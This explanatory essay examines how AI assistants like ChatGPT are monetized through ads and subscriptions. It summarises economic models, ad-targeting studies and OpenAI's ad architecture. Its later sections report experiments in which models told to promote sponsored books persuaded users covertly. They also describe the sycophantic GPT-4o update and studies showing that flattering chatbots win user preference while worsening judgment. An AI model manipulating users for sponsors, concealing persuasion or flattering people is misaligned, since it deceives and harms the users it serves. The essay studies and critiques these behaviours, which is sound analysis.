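As in video, a plan with ads competes with the same company's paid plans, so ads also affect people who never see them. *Monetizing Intelligence*, by Yuhang Ji, Fasheng Xu and Tianjun Feng, analyzes the consequences for a single company that sells an assistant and designs all its plans together.

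Each user has a type between 0 and 1, which is how much they would pay for one unit of useful quality. Users are spread evenly over this range. Quality, q, can mean a better model, more computing per answer or higher limits, and supplying it to one user costs q²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last. The company knows how types are spread but can't see any individual user's type, so it has to set qualities and prices that lead people to choose the plans meant for them.

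Suppose the company improves the plan for type 0.75. That user would pay 0.75 more for each extra unit of quality. But the quarter of users with higher types would then find this plan more tempting, and the company would have to cut their prices to keep them on their own plans, which costs it 0.25 per unit. The difference of 0.5 is the user's "virtual value", or what an extra unit of quality is worth to the company after those price cuts. With users spread evenly, a type's virtual value is one less than twice the type.

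Without ads, the company raises the quality offered to each type of user until the cost of another unit equals that type's virtual value. Type 1 gets quality 1 at a price of 0.75, and type 0.75 gets quality 0.5 at a price of 0.3125. Type 1 would pay up to 1, but the company charges 0.25 less because at a higher price that user would choose a cheaper plan.

Types below 0.5 get nothing because their virtual value is negative, though some of them would be worth serving. For example, quality of 0.4 costs 0.08 to supply and is worth 0.16 to type 0.4. But if the company offered it cheaply enough for type 0.4 to buy, it would lose more revenue from higher types than it would gain from the added sales.

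### How ads change every plan

With ads, users care about effective quality, which is the quality left after accounting for the harm ads do. If full advertising reduces an assistant's usefulness by 60%, a plan with quality 0.5 and full ads has an effective quality of 0.2. Ji, Xu and Feng consider two ways ads could do this harm: sponsors may influence the answers, or users may trust the assistant less and tell it less about themselves. They cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation.

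Ad revenue in the model also has two parts. One depends only on how much advertising the user sees. The other grows with the assistant's quality, since a better assistant can more accurately infer what people want and match ads to it. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its examples, in which full advertising reduces the assistant's quality by 60%.

| User type | Fees only | Fees and ads | Value to the user after paying |
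|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No useful service | No useful service | Stays at 0 |
| 0.5 | No useful service | Effective quality 0.08 for 0.03, with full ads | Rises from 0 to 0.01 |
| 0.75 | Quality 0.5 for 0.3125 | Effective quality 0.24 for 0.14, with ads at about 70% of the maximum | Falls from 0.06 to 0.04 |
| 1 | Quality 1 for 0.75 | Quality 1 for 0.79, without ads | Falls from 0.25 to 0.21 |

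A type 0.5 user gets a usable assistant for the first time, because improving the service now also increases ad revenue. If ad revenue didn't depend on quality, the company would show this user as many ads as possible and still provide nothing useful. In this illustration, everyone between 0.25 and about 0.67 gains, and everyone above that loses.

Users in the middle lose because they get a worse service, though at a lower price. Type 1 users get the same service as before but pay 5% more, because the middle plans have become less attractive and the company no longer has to offer its best customers such a good deal to stop them switching down. If advertisers then pay more per view, the company lowers the price of plans with some ads and raises the price of the ad-free plan again. Netflix also widened the gap between these prices, but it raised both, so its history only partly fits the prediction.

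Users as a group lose in this illustration, because the losses at the top are larger than the gains lower down. The company gains more than users lose, so the combined total rises. Ji, Xu and Feng show that this total always rises when plans with some ads exist alongside ad-free ones, although they don't count advertisers' gains. A company can therefore say truthfully that ads have widened access, even when part of its gain comes from losses to existing subscribers.

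### How much advertising to allow

Limiting ads makes cheap plans more useful but reduces the revenue that funds them. Ji, Xu and Feng analyze a case where full advertising would cut quality by 90% and ad revenue rises steeply with quality. The total benefit to users is about 0.042 if ads are banned, 0.032 if they are unlimited and 0.049 if the company can use at most 78% of the maximum. The moderate limit helps even people who see no ads, because better cheap plans force the company to offer a better deal to everyone on higher plans. A much stricter limit is worse for users than a ban, because most of the people whose service ads had funded lose it, while the remaining ads still reduce the quality of the middle plans.

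The paper shows only that a moderate limit can be best. In the illustration behind the table, slightly tightening the limit from the maximum would hurt users, because some people just above type 0.25 would lose their service altogether. The right limit depends on how much ads damage the answers and how much ad revenue depends on quality, and Ji, Xu and Feng don't estimate either from real data. In their model, a limit also can't raise the company's profit, so a company would need an outside reason to adopt one, such as competition, a public promise or the law.

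If ads did very little damage, the company would put them on every plan, including the most expensive. OpenAI promises answer independence, which means keeping sponsors out of the answers. This protects users, but it also gives the company more incentive to put ads on Plus and Pro, because subscribers would have less reason to pay to avoid them. A company that wants to keep an ad-free plan should therefore make a separate promise to do so.

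Cheaper computing should help users. In the model, it leads to better quality, fewer ads on ad-supported plans, and more people on ad-free plans. Ad revenue can rise at the same time because each remaining ad is worth more. In one of the paper's examples, halving the cost of quality raises ad revenue by about 3.6% although nobody sees more ads.

Paid plans could eventually disappear if advertising became much more profitable. Ji, Xu and Feng consider three groups of users and a fixed limit on how good the assistant can be. As ad revenue comes to depend more on quality, the company first gives the lowest group a useful plan of its own. Later it improves the cheaper plans until all three groups have the best assistant and full advertising, so nobody has a reason to pay for a different plan. ChatGPT's advertising, at $2.50 a user, is far from profitable enough for this to happen.

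The model assumes a monopoly, so its prices apply less well to a market where people can switch to Gemini or Claude. It also assumes that the people who would pay most for quality are the ones ads hurt most. Like the television models, it gives less weight to a poor person's needs than to a rich person's.

### When an ad is worth showing

A company that has chosen its plans still has to decide which answers carry an ad. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that makes this decision every time a free user asks something. The user then either reads the answer or goes elsewhere. Good experiences with ad-free answers make people more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. Ads make them more likely to leave, although some may subscribe because they are tired of ads.

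The company's best policy is to show an ad only when the ad immediately earns more than an ad-free answer is worth in the long term. Suppose a new subscriber is worth $100 in future profit, and leaving out an ad raises the chance that a user eventually subscribes by 0.05 percentage points. The ad-free answer is then worth 5 cents. If a click pays $1.72 and 2% of users would click, the ad earns 3.4 cents and the company should leave it out. If the question is about mattresses and 5% would click, the ad earns 8.6 cents and the company should show it.

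Competition raises the value of the ad-free answer because an annoyed user can switch to a rival. If that risk adds 4 cents, the ad-free answer is worth 9 cents, and even the mattress question should be answered without an ad. Zhang and colleagues also simulated companies with different policies. Those that showed many ads earned more at first, but they lost users and were slower to gain subscribers. Switching to ad-free answers later didn't make up for this.

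This restraint depends on the company caring about the future. If ads didn't affect retention or subscriptions, the company's best policy would be to show an ad whenever it earned something. A company that has to hit a revenue target this quarter may behave as if that were true. Competition also restrains only what users notice. People may leave because of an ad, but they're unlikely to switch because of a slanted answer they took for an honest one. And if Google puts ads in the Gemini app, people who leave ChatGPT to avoid ads will have one fewer alternative.

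Surveys suggest that most free users would put up with ads. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of 409 users of AI assistants and similar products said they would keep using free plans that had ads. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found in experiments that free users preferred an ad-supported model, while paying users preferred a subscription. These results support offering both plans, although people who have already chosen a free product are bound to be less keen on paying. Forrester's respondents also disliked ads that blur the line between information and promotion, so their tolerance of labelled ads is weak evidence of how they would react if advertisers influenced the answers.

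### Who sees the ads

Under the cutoff rule, people who are unlikely ever to pay would get the most ads, because an ad-free answer is worth more to the company when the user might subscribe. This is uncomfortable because many of those people will be poor.

ChatGPT shows some evidence of this pattern. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings article, discusses a large analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial groups, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They ran more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts and collected 3,602 ads, about three per hundred conversations.

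Accounts that represented lower-income areas were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to a fall of almost two thirds over a difference of $50,000. If an account in the poorer area saw ads in 4% of conversations, a similar one in the richer area would see them in about 1.5%. The 2% is rounded, so the real gap could be noticeably larger or smaller. The researchers found no statistically significant link with race, but they didn't have enough accounts to rule one out.

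The study can't explain the income gap. OpenAI's system may assign different values to some users, advertisers may want to reach lower-income customers, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that attracted more ads. The study also used artificial accounts, and the gap is probably wider among real users, because people with more money are more likely to buy Plus and see no ads.

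So far, poorer users see more ads, but nothing in the study suggests that the advice they get is worse or less honest. The researchers found the ads clearly separated from the answers. If sponsors began to influence the answers, these users would receive most of the bad advice and be the least able to pay for a second opinion.

An answer with a labelled ad under it is better than no answer, which is the best argument for accepting this risk, but a free plan doesn't always need ads. Computing for a billion free users at $5 each a year would cost about $5 billion, a tenth of OpenAI's revenue at its current rate. Subscribers and businesses already cover most of that, and at Anthropic they pay for the whole free plan. Ads become easier to justify as the free plan gets better and more expensive to run, provided the extra money goes into improving it.

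### Letting people avoid ads without paying

ChatGPT's free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day, The Decoder reports. TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT’s ad-free option so you don’t have to* adds that they may also lose some features, and describes OpenAI as evasive about the details.

In the model by Ji, Xu and Feng, a company would never offer this choice, because everyone in the lower half of the range gets the maximum number of ads. Their basic model leaves out people who value the assistant equally but feel very differently about ads. In reality, some people with little money dislike ads intensely, and the opt-out gives them something that a more expensive plan can't. It suits someone who wants to ask a few important questions without ads, but it is much less useful to someone who relies on the assistant all day.

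If a free user costs $5 a year and ads bring in $1, the company could remove the ads, offer a fifth fewer messages and be no worse off, assuming costs rise in proportion to messages. If ads bring in $2.50, it would have to cut messages by half. A cut larger than needed to replace the lost ad revenue would push people back towards ads. OpenAI should therefore publish the message limits with and without ads, so that users can judge the exchange before they accept it.

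Go subscribers, who pay and still see ads, don't have this choice. Suppose ads bring in $10 a year from each of them, four times the average for all users. OpenAI could remove the ads and recover the money by charging about 83 cents more a month. It may be reluctant because some people would leave Plus for an ad-free Go. At today's prices, OpenAI would lose $144 a year for each subscriber who switched from Plus to Go, about as much as the ads bring in from 14 Go subscribers.

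The same conflict keeps the middle plans poor in *Monetizing Intelligence*, and a company can reduce it by making its plans differ in other ways. OpenAI could remove ads from Go and still give Plus higher limits and longer memory. If that still cost too much, it could let Go subscribers give up some messages to avoid ads, as it already does for free users. Making up for $10 a year of ads would probably take a bigger cut in messages for a Go subscriber than for a free user, but Go's limits are also higher.

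## Keeping sponsors out of the answers

ChatGPT's ads appear in a box under the reply, where people can easily ignore them. Shops earn much less from each visitor these ads bring than from one who arrives through a Google ad. OpenAI could charge advertisers more by moving sponsored content closer to the answer, but each step closer would make it harder for users to tell whose advice they are reading.

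### Four places to put a sponsor

Suppose Northway, the insurer in the earlier example, wants to reach people who ask an assistant about travel insurance. The safest arrangement for users is a labelled ad beside an answer that would have been the same without it. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* compares this format to old web banners, which advertisers already know how to buy. A traveller may still choose Northway because of the ad, but the assistant hasn't said anything on Northway's behalf.

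The company could instead sell places in a list, as Amazon does in its product search. If the assistant shows five insurers, Northway could pay to come first. That placement is worth more to Northway because travellers see it while they are comparing policies. The order then no longer depends only on what suits the traveller, even if every description is accurate. A label shows that Northway paid, but not which insurer would otherwise have come first or whether a better one dropped off the list to make room.

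Readers can't skip sponsored text inside the answer as they would an ad in a box, and the rest of the answer makes it more credible. The assistant might write, in the same style as the sentences around it, that Northway offers medical support by phone at any hour. To keep that honest, the company running the assistant would have to label the sentence as sponsored, check the claim, and add that Northway doesn't cover existing heart conditions. Northway probably wouldn't pay much for an ad that disclosed that exclusion.

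Finally, the company could tell the model to promote Northway. The sponsor would then be paying to set the model's goal instead of buying ad space. Without saying anything false, the model could find out what worries the traveller, pick the facts that make Northway look best and respond to each doubt.

### Position and persuasion

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how strongly some of these arrangements influence people. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each browsed a real catalogue of Kindle books and picked one to receive afterwards. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were on average no better or worse than the others, and a reader picking at random would choose one 20% of the time.

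One group used a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results without disclosing it. The other four groups talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The assistant put sponsored books first in a row of recommendations that people could swipe through. For one of these groups it used the books' original descriptions, and for the other three the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

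| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books moved up | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero.

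Putting sponsored books first made little difference. The 26.8% is somewhat above chance, but it isn't reliably higher than the figure for search. Telling the model to persuade raised it by another 34 percentage points, with the books in the same position on the same screen. People's choices changed mostly because of what the assistant said about the books.

Selling the top place can still do harm. Participants could swipe past the first book to the next one, but when an assistant names only one insurer, the traveller has no other to look at, and an insurer that buys the top place buys the whole recommendation.

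The effect may be a different size for larger purchases. The participants weren't spending their own money, and many may have had only a vague idea of what to read next. Someone buying a car has more reason to check what the assistant says. But an insurance policy is harder to judge from its description than a book is, so advice on insurance could be at least as easy to slant as advice on books.

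Salvi and colleagues found no reliable differences between the five models. Anthropic keeps ads out of its own app, but its model also promoted the sponsored books when the researchers told it to, so people who use Claude through another company's shopping service can't assume Anthropic's policy protects them.

Users' satisfaction wouldn't have revealed the problem, because people who talked to an assistant were happier with the experience than people who used the search engine. When the researchers offered everyone $1 in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by about five points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by about one point in the search group.

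Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by the choices they were persuaded to make. However, the participants hadn't read the book yet, so they were judging the assistant's description of it as much as the book itself. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. This suggests that labelled ads don't bother users much, but such measures could look just as good if sponsors were steering users without their noticing.

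### Why labels are not enough

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that labels and a warning would make the persuasion less effective. With both in place, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Judging by the reported standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to no fall. Even with a 12-point fall, nearly half of the participants would have chosen a sponsored book.

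A "Sponsored" label shows that someone paid, but it doesn't make the assistant's arguments less persuasive. If a reader asks for a novel with a slow-burning plot and the assistant explains that a sponsored novel has one, that reason sounds just as good with the label next to it. To discount it properly, the reader would need to know which other suitable novels the assistant left out.

Labels helped people notice the promotion, but detection accuracy reached only 35.1%. Without labels, just 22.3% of people in the main persuasion group reported any bias. The books those people named were usually sponsored, so the difficulty was in suspecting the assistant at all.

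Telling the model to hide its intentions cut its effect, measured against random choice, by about half. But 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, twice the share that random choice would give, and detection accuracy fell to 9.5%. A company worried about a scandal could therefore choose the subtle version and still have something valuable to sell.

In an earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 participants used a chatbot whose replies contained no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. They struggled to spot the ads and rated the replies with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive, which shows why a company might be tempted to leave out the labels. The models were much weaker than today's, so the study is a poor guide to how persuasive such ads would be now.

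The model that writes the answer should therefore not promote anyone. Labels are useful for ads that are separate from the answer, but they can't make a persuasive assistant impartial.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

In October 2026 OpenAI described how it separates the two jobs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the account. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that they sleep on their side, have $600 to spend and want help choosing a mattress. One system writes the answer. Another looks for an ad, in these steps:

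1. It turns the conversation into search queries, perhaps "mattress for side sleepers", and into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It searches an index for ads whose numbers are close to those of the conversation. The search is approximate, which saves it from comparing the conversation with every ad.
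3. A language model that OpenAI has trained for this task interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
4. Other software checks whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates.
5. An auction determines which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
6. A last check can block an ad that is inappropriate or has arrived too late.

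The ad then appears below the reply. A different language model writes a neutral introduction to it.

Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the model in the ad system interprets what a user wants over several turns of a conversation. Advertisers have limited influence over this matching. According to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, they can supply "context hints" about relevant topics, but a hint doesn't guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. Advertisers can't see the queries OpenAI's system writes, and OpenAI has no plans to show them which prompts led to their ads, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

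The help page calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In a common version of this design, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's weighted bid. Suppose one mattress company bids $5 a click and has a relevance score of 0.4, while another bids $3 and scores 0.8. The second company wins by 2.4 to 2.0 despite its lower bid, and pays $2.50 a click, because $2.50 times 0.8 is 2.0.

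Weighting ads by relevance protects users from ads unrelated to their question, but it can't ensure that the product is good. An ad for a poor mattress can be highly relevant to someone who wants a mattress. An honest answer above the ad helps the user tell good products from poor ones.

OpenAI uses separate services, models and code for ads so that a delay on the advertising side doesn't hold up the answer. The company therefore has an engineering reason to keep the two apart, as well as an ethical one. AI Beat (2026), summarising an outside analysis of ChatGPT's web traffic, reports that ads reach the browser in the same data stream as the answer, as distinct objects between pieces of text. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, since separate systems can send their output through the same channel.

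Keeping sponsors out of the answers depends mainly on whether information about an ad can reach the model that writes them. According to the website Stellar Moments, which summarized an interview with OpenAI's Asad Awan, that model has no information about which ad is on the screen. Users can press a button to ask ChatGPT about an ad, which works like pasting a link into the conversation. The sponsor's claims then reach the model at the user's request, and the model should treat them as claims to check.

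If these descriptions are accurate, information flows from the conversation to the ads but normally not back, so a company can't get more favorable wording in that answer by bidding more for a click. But almost all of this depends on OpenAI's own statements, and the data that reaches a browser can't show what instructions the answering model received.

### Which data the ad system uses

OpenAI's descriptions of the data behind the ads seem to conflict. The February account included past chats and earlier reactions to ads. In late August, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the system used only the current topic, the user's rough location and the type of device. It would use past chats only if the user opted in.

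Both can be true. OpenAI explained on the day of Pogorelec's report that the rules depend on the country and the user's settings. The system always uses the current conversation. It can also draw on other chats and the user's history with ads but, according to OpenAI's help pages, only if ad personalisation is on. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Pogorelec doesn't name a region but probably describes the European arrangement, since OpenAI was opening ad sales to more advertisers there that day.

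Turning personalisation off limits what the system knows about a person, but a single conversation can still reveal a lot. A traveller asking about insurance may mention a heart condition in the same message. OpenAI's policy keeps ads away from health topics, so ChatGPT should show none here, but only if the software detects that the question is also about health. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, expresses doubt that a language model can reliably pick out sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. Missing a sensitive topic exposes the user to an unsuitable ad but doesn't by itself change the answer.

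### What the separation leaves open

Separate software stops an advertiser from changing an answer through the ad system. Money can still influence the product, mainly through the decisions of people who run both sides of the business.

One of these decisions is which topics to improve. Suppose a company can assign ten engineers to improve its answers about either hotel bookings or tenants' rights. Hotels pay for clicks and tenants' associations mostly don't, so the company has a reason to choose hotels. Over several years the assistant gets better at helping people buy things than at helping them with problems that cost nothing to solve, even though no answer becomes false. The same incentive could affect how answers end. After explaining how to sleep better, the assistant might offer to compare mattresses, which gives the ad system a topic to match ads to. Nobody would have paid for that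 offer, and it would appear even when no mattress company was advertising.

Ads can also change in appearance while the answer stays the same. In October OpenAI introduced ads with product pictures, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The example there shows the ads while ChatGPT is generating an image, when the user has little else to look at. OpenAI now also changes ads automatically unless the advertiser opts out, as Southern reported in *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*.

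Ads could also start to sound more like the answer. OpenAI is introducing a tool that adapts an ad's wording to the conversation, according to 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*. A mattress ad might then mention side sleepers because the user did. In the book experiments, what the assistant said mattered far more than the book's position, so adapted wording deserves closer attention than a bigger or brighter ad box. Such wording probably has less effect in a labelled ad than in the assistant's own recommendation, but Salvi and colleagues didn't test that.

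In September, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents, which use a model on the sponsor's behalf. People reach one by clicking an ad, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes an agent that answers questions, recommends products and collects possible customers' details. For advertisers, this replaces a web page with something closer to a salesperson. According to 최, OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's original chat.

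That is much better than giving the same job to the assistant, because the user has chosen to talk to a business and can go back to ChatGPT for a second opinion. But in the closest result from the book experiments, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book despite labels and a warning, so the label alone may not put people sufficiently on guard. If the agent looks and sounds like ChatGPT, people may trust it as they trust the assistant. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving sponsored agents a different appearance and adding a button that asks ChatGPT to check what the agent just said.

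Shopping commissions are harder to separate from answers, because the company earns them on products the assistant recommends. When OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on completed purchases but said the fee didn't influence product results. However, when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered OpenAI's checkout. That may be convenient for the buyer, but it favours sellers who pay OpenAI.

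Charging every merchant the same rate would still give the company an incentive to have the assistant recommend expensive products. At 2%, the company earns $20 on a $1,000 mattress and $6 on a $300 one. A fixed fee per sale would remove that incentive, but the company would still gain when the assistant recommends buying something, as with human advisers. The company could weaken both incentives by ranking products without information about fees, and by not judging the people who design the ranking on how much users buy.

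The same applies to staff elsewhere in the company. An engineer who improves answers might never see an advertiser's name but still know that the ad business missed its target last quarter. A manager could ask for longer product comparisons, saying that users like them, when the real reason is that they bring in more clicks. The engineer would find it hard to object, since users may well like them.

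Stellar Moments reports that Awan, when asked whether the barrier might erode as the advertising division grows, answered that all of OpenAI's products depend on trust and that the company has other sources of revenue. Digiday similarly describes the advertising plans as depending on people's trust in ChatGPT. The fear of losing that trust deters blatant sponsorship much more than it deters small changes that each have a plausible benefit for users.

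Newspapers faced a similar problem and often kept their advertising staff away from editors. An AI company could give the answer team its own managers, keep advertisers' bids and sales targets from the team, and exclude ad revenue from its bonuses. It could also require the advertising team to request any change to the answers in writing, so that someone outside both teams can review the request. These rules won't work if the chief executive overrides them when money is short, but they would at least leave a record of the override.

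## Choosing what the assistant is trained and measured on

Keeping ads and answers apart stops an advertiser from changing what an assistant says, but the company's own need for revenue can still change it. Managers choose which version of the model to release partly by how it affects use, and engineers train the model partly on the answers users liked. These choices can produce an assistant that tells people what they want to hear, even if nobody involved is thinking about advertisers.

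*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI came to measure and pursue frequent use of ChatGPT, drawing on The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023 the company hired a firm to measure how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among staff. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. That October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT had no ads until February 2026, so a company can pursue return visits without them.

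### What length and flattery are worth

Suppose a company has two versions of its assistant. One answers a question in one turn (a message and a reply). The other spreads the same answer over three turns. Each user asks three questions a week, computing costs half a cent a turn, and an ad slot earns one cent a turn.

| Per user per week | One-turn version | Three-turn version |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3 | 9 |
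| Computing cost | 1.5 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Ad revenue, if there are ads | 3 cents | 9 cents |
| Ad revenue minus computing | 1.5 cents | 4.5 cents |

With ads, the company earns three times as much from the slower version. Under a flat fee, its revenue is the same either way, but the slower version costs 3 cents more, so the company makes more profit when the assistant is brief.

Ads reward length only if an extra turn earns more than it costs. If ads earned 0.13 cents a message, the rough average for ChatGPT before the holidays, the company in this example would lose money on every turn and would prefer short answers too. But that average includes many messages without ads, and extra turns about something to buy could easily earn more than they cost.

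Flattery can raise revenue under either subscriptions or advertising. Suppose subscribers pay $20 a month and 90% of them renew each month. If a more flattering version of the assistant raised that to 92%, it would bring in 40 cents more per subscriber the next month. If the effect lasted, the average subscriber would make 11.5 further payments instead of 9, adding $50 in revenue. An ad-funded company also gains if flattered users come back with more questions.

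Under a flat fee, the company's incentive to keep conversations short is also weaker than it first appears. The one-turn version saves about 13 cents a month per user. If drawing out the conversation made people feel attached to the assistant and raised renewals by just 0.7 percentage points, the company would earn more from the slower version.

ChatGPT has had a habit like the three-turn version. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) introduced an early March update meant to make everyday conversations flow better. Later that month, OpenAI adjusted the model to use fewer teasing endings, such as "you'll never believe", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. Users had complained that the endings were meant to keep them talking, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. The ad test had started only a month earlier, which is weak evidence that ads were the cause,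 since a model can pick up such habits from user ratings alone.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case of ratings changing an assistant's answers predates ads in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

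OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, including ones for accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

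Giving user ratings more weight can change the model's behaviour, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though both signals are unchanged and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

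OpenAI thinks something like this happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that investigated found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

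Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried it preferred its responses and were more likely to return each day, four employees told the Times. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate people and keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway because those users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

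In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added that it would block a release over behaviour problems even if the A/B results were good. The second promise is more useful, because users may stay satisfied for a long time with an assistant that flatters them.

Withdrawing the update didn't solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also called too sycophantic. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 validated people less, and some users found it cold. Turley wrote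 in his October message that the safer version wasn't connecting with people.

OpenAI's assistant became more flattering while the company was using return visits to judge it. The assistant had no ads, so advertisers can't have caused the change. This doesn't prove that subscriptions did, since OpenAI also wanted more free users and needed to impress investors.

### Whether people return to an assistant that flatters them

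The employees' account of the A/B test gives no numbers, but it is rare evidence of what users did, since most experiments ask people what they would do.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

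The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

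That 13% is a difference of about 0.6 points in average ratings on a seven-point scale, so it doesn't mean that 13% more people would come back. The comparison may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Many people would rather return to a flattering chatbot than to a scolding one, but that doesn't show they prefer flattery to balanced advice.

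In one experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

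Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day, and the rest used no chatbot. Throughout the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one. But they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. A company that surveyed users after each conversation would have preferred the sycophantic version in every week of the study and missed the difference in social satisfaction.

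*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that demand for flattery has a limit. The study gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

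The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. On average, it still moved people away from their initial leaning and made their answers more accurate on questions with a correct solution, presumably because it also mentioned things they had overlooked. People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They found it less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the last difference could be due to chance. The more sycophantic chatbot also increased their certainty more than the ordinary one did and apparently reduced their errors less.

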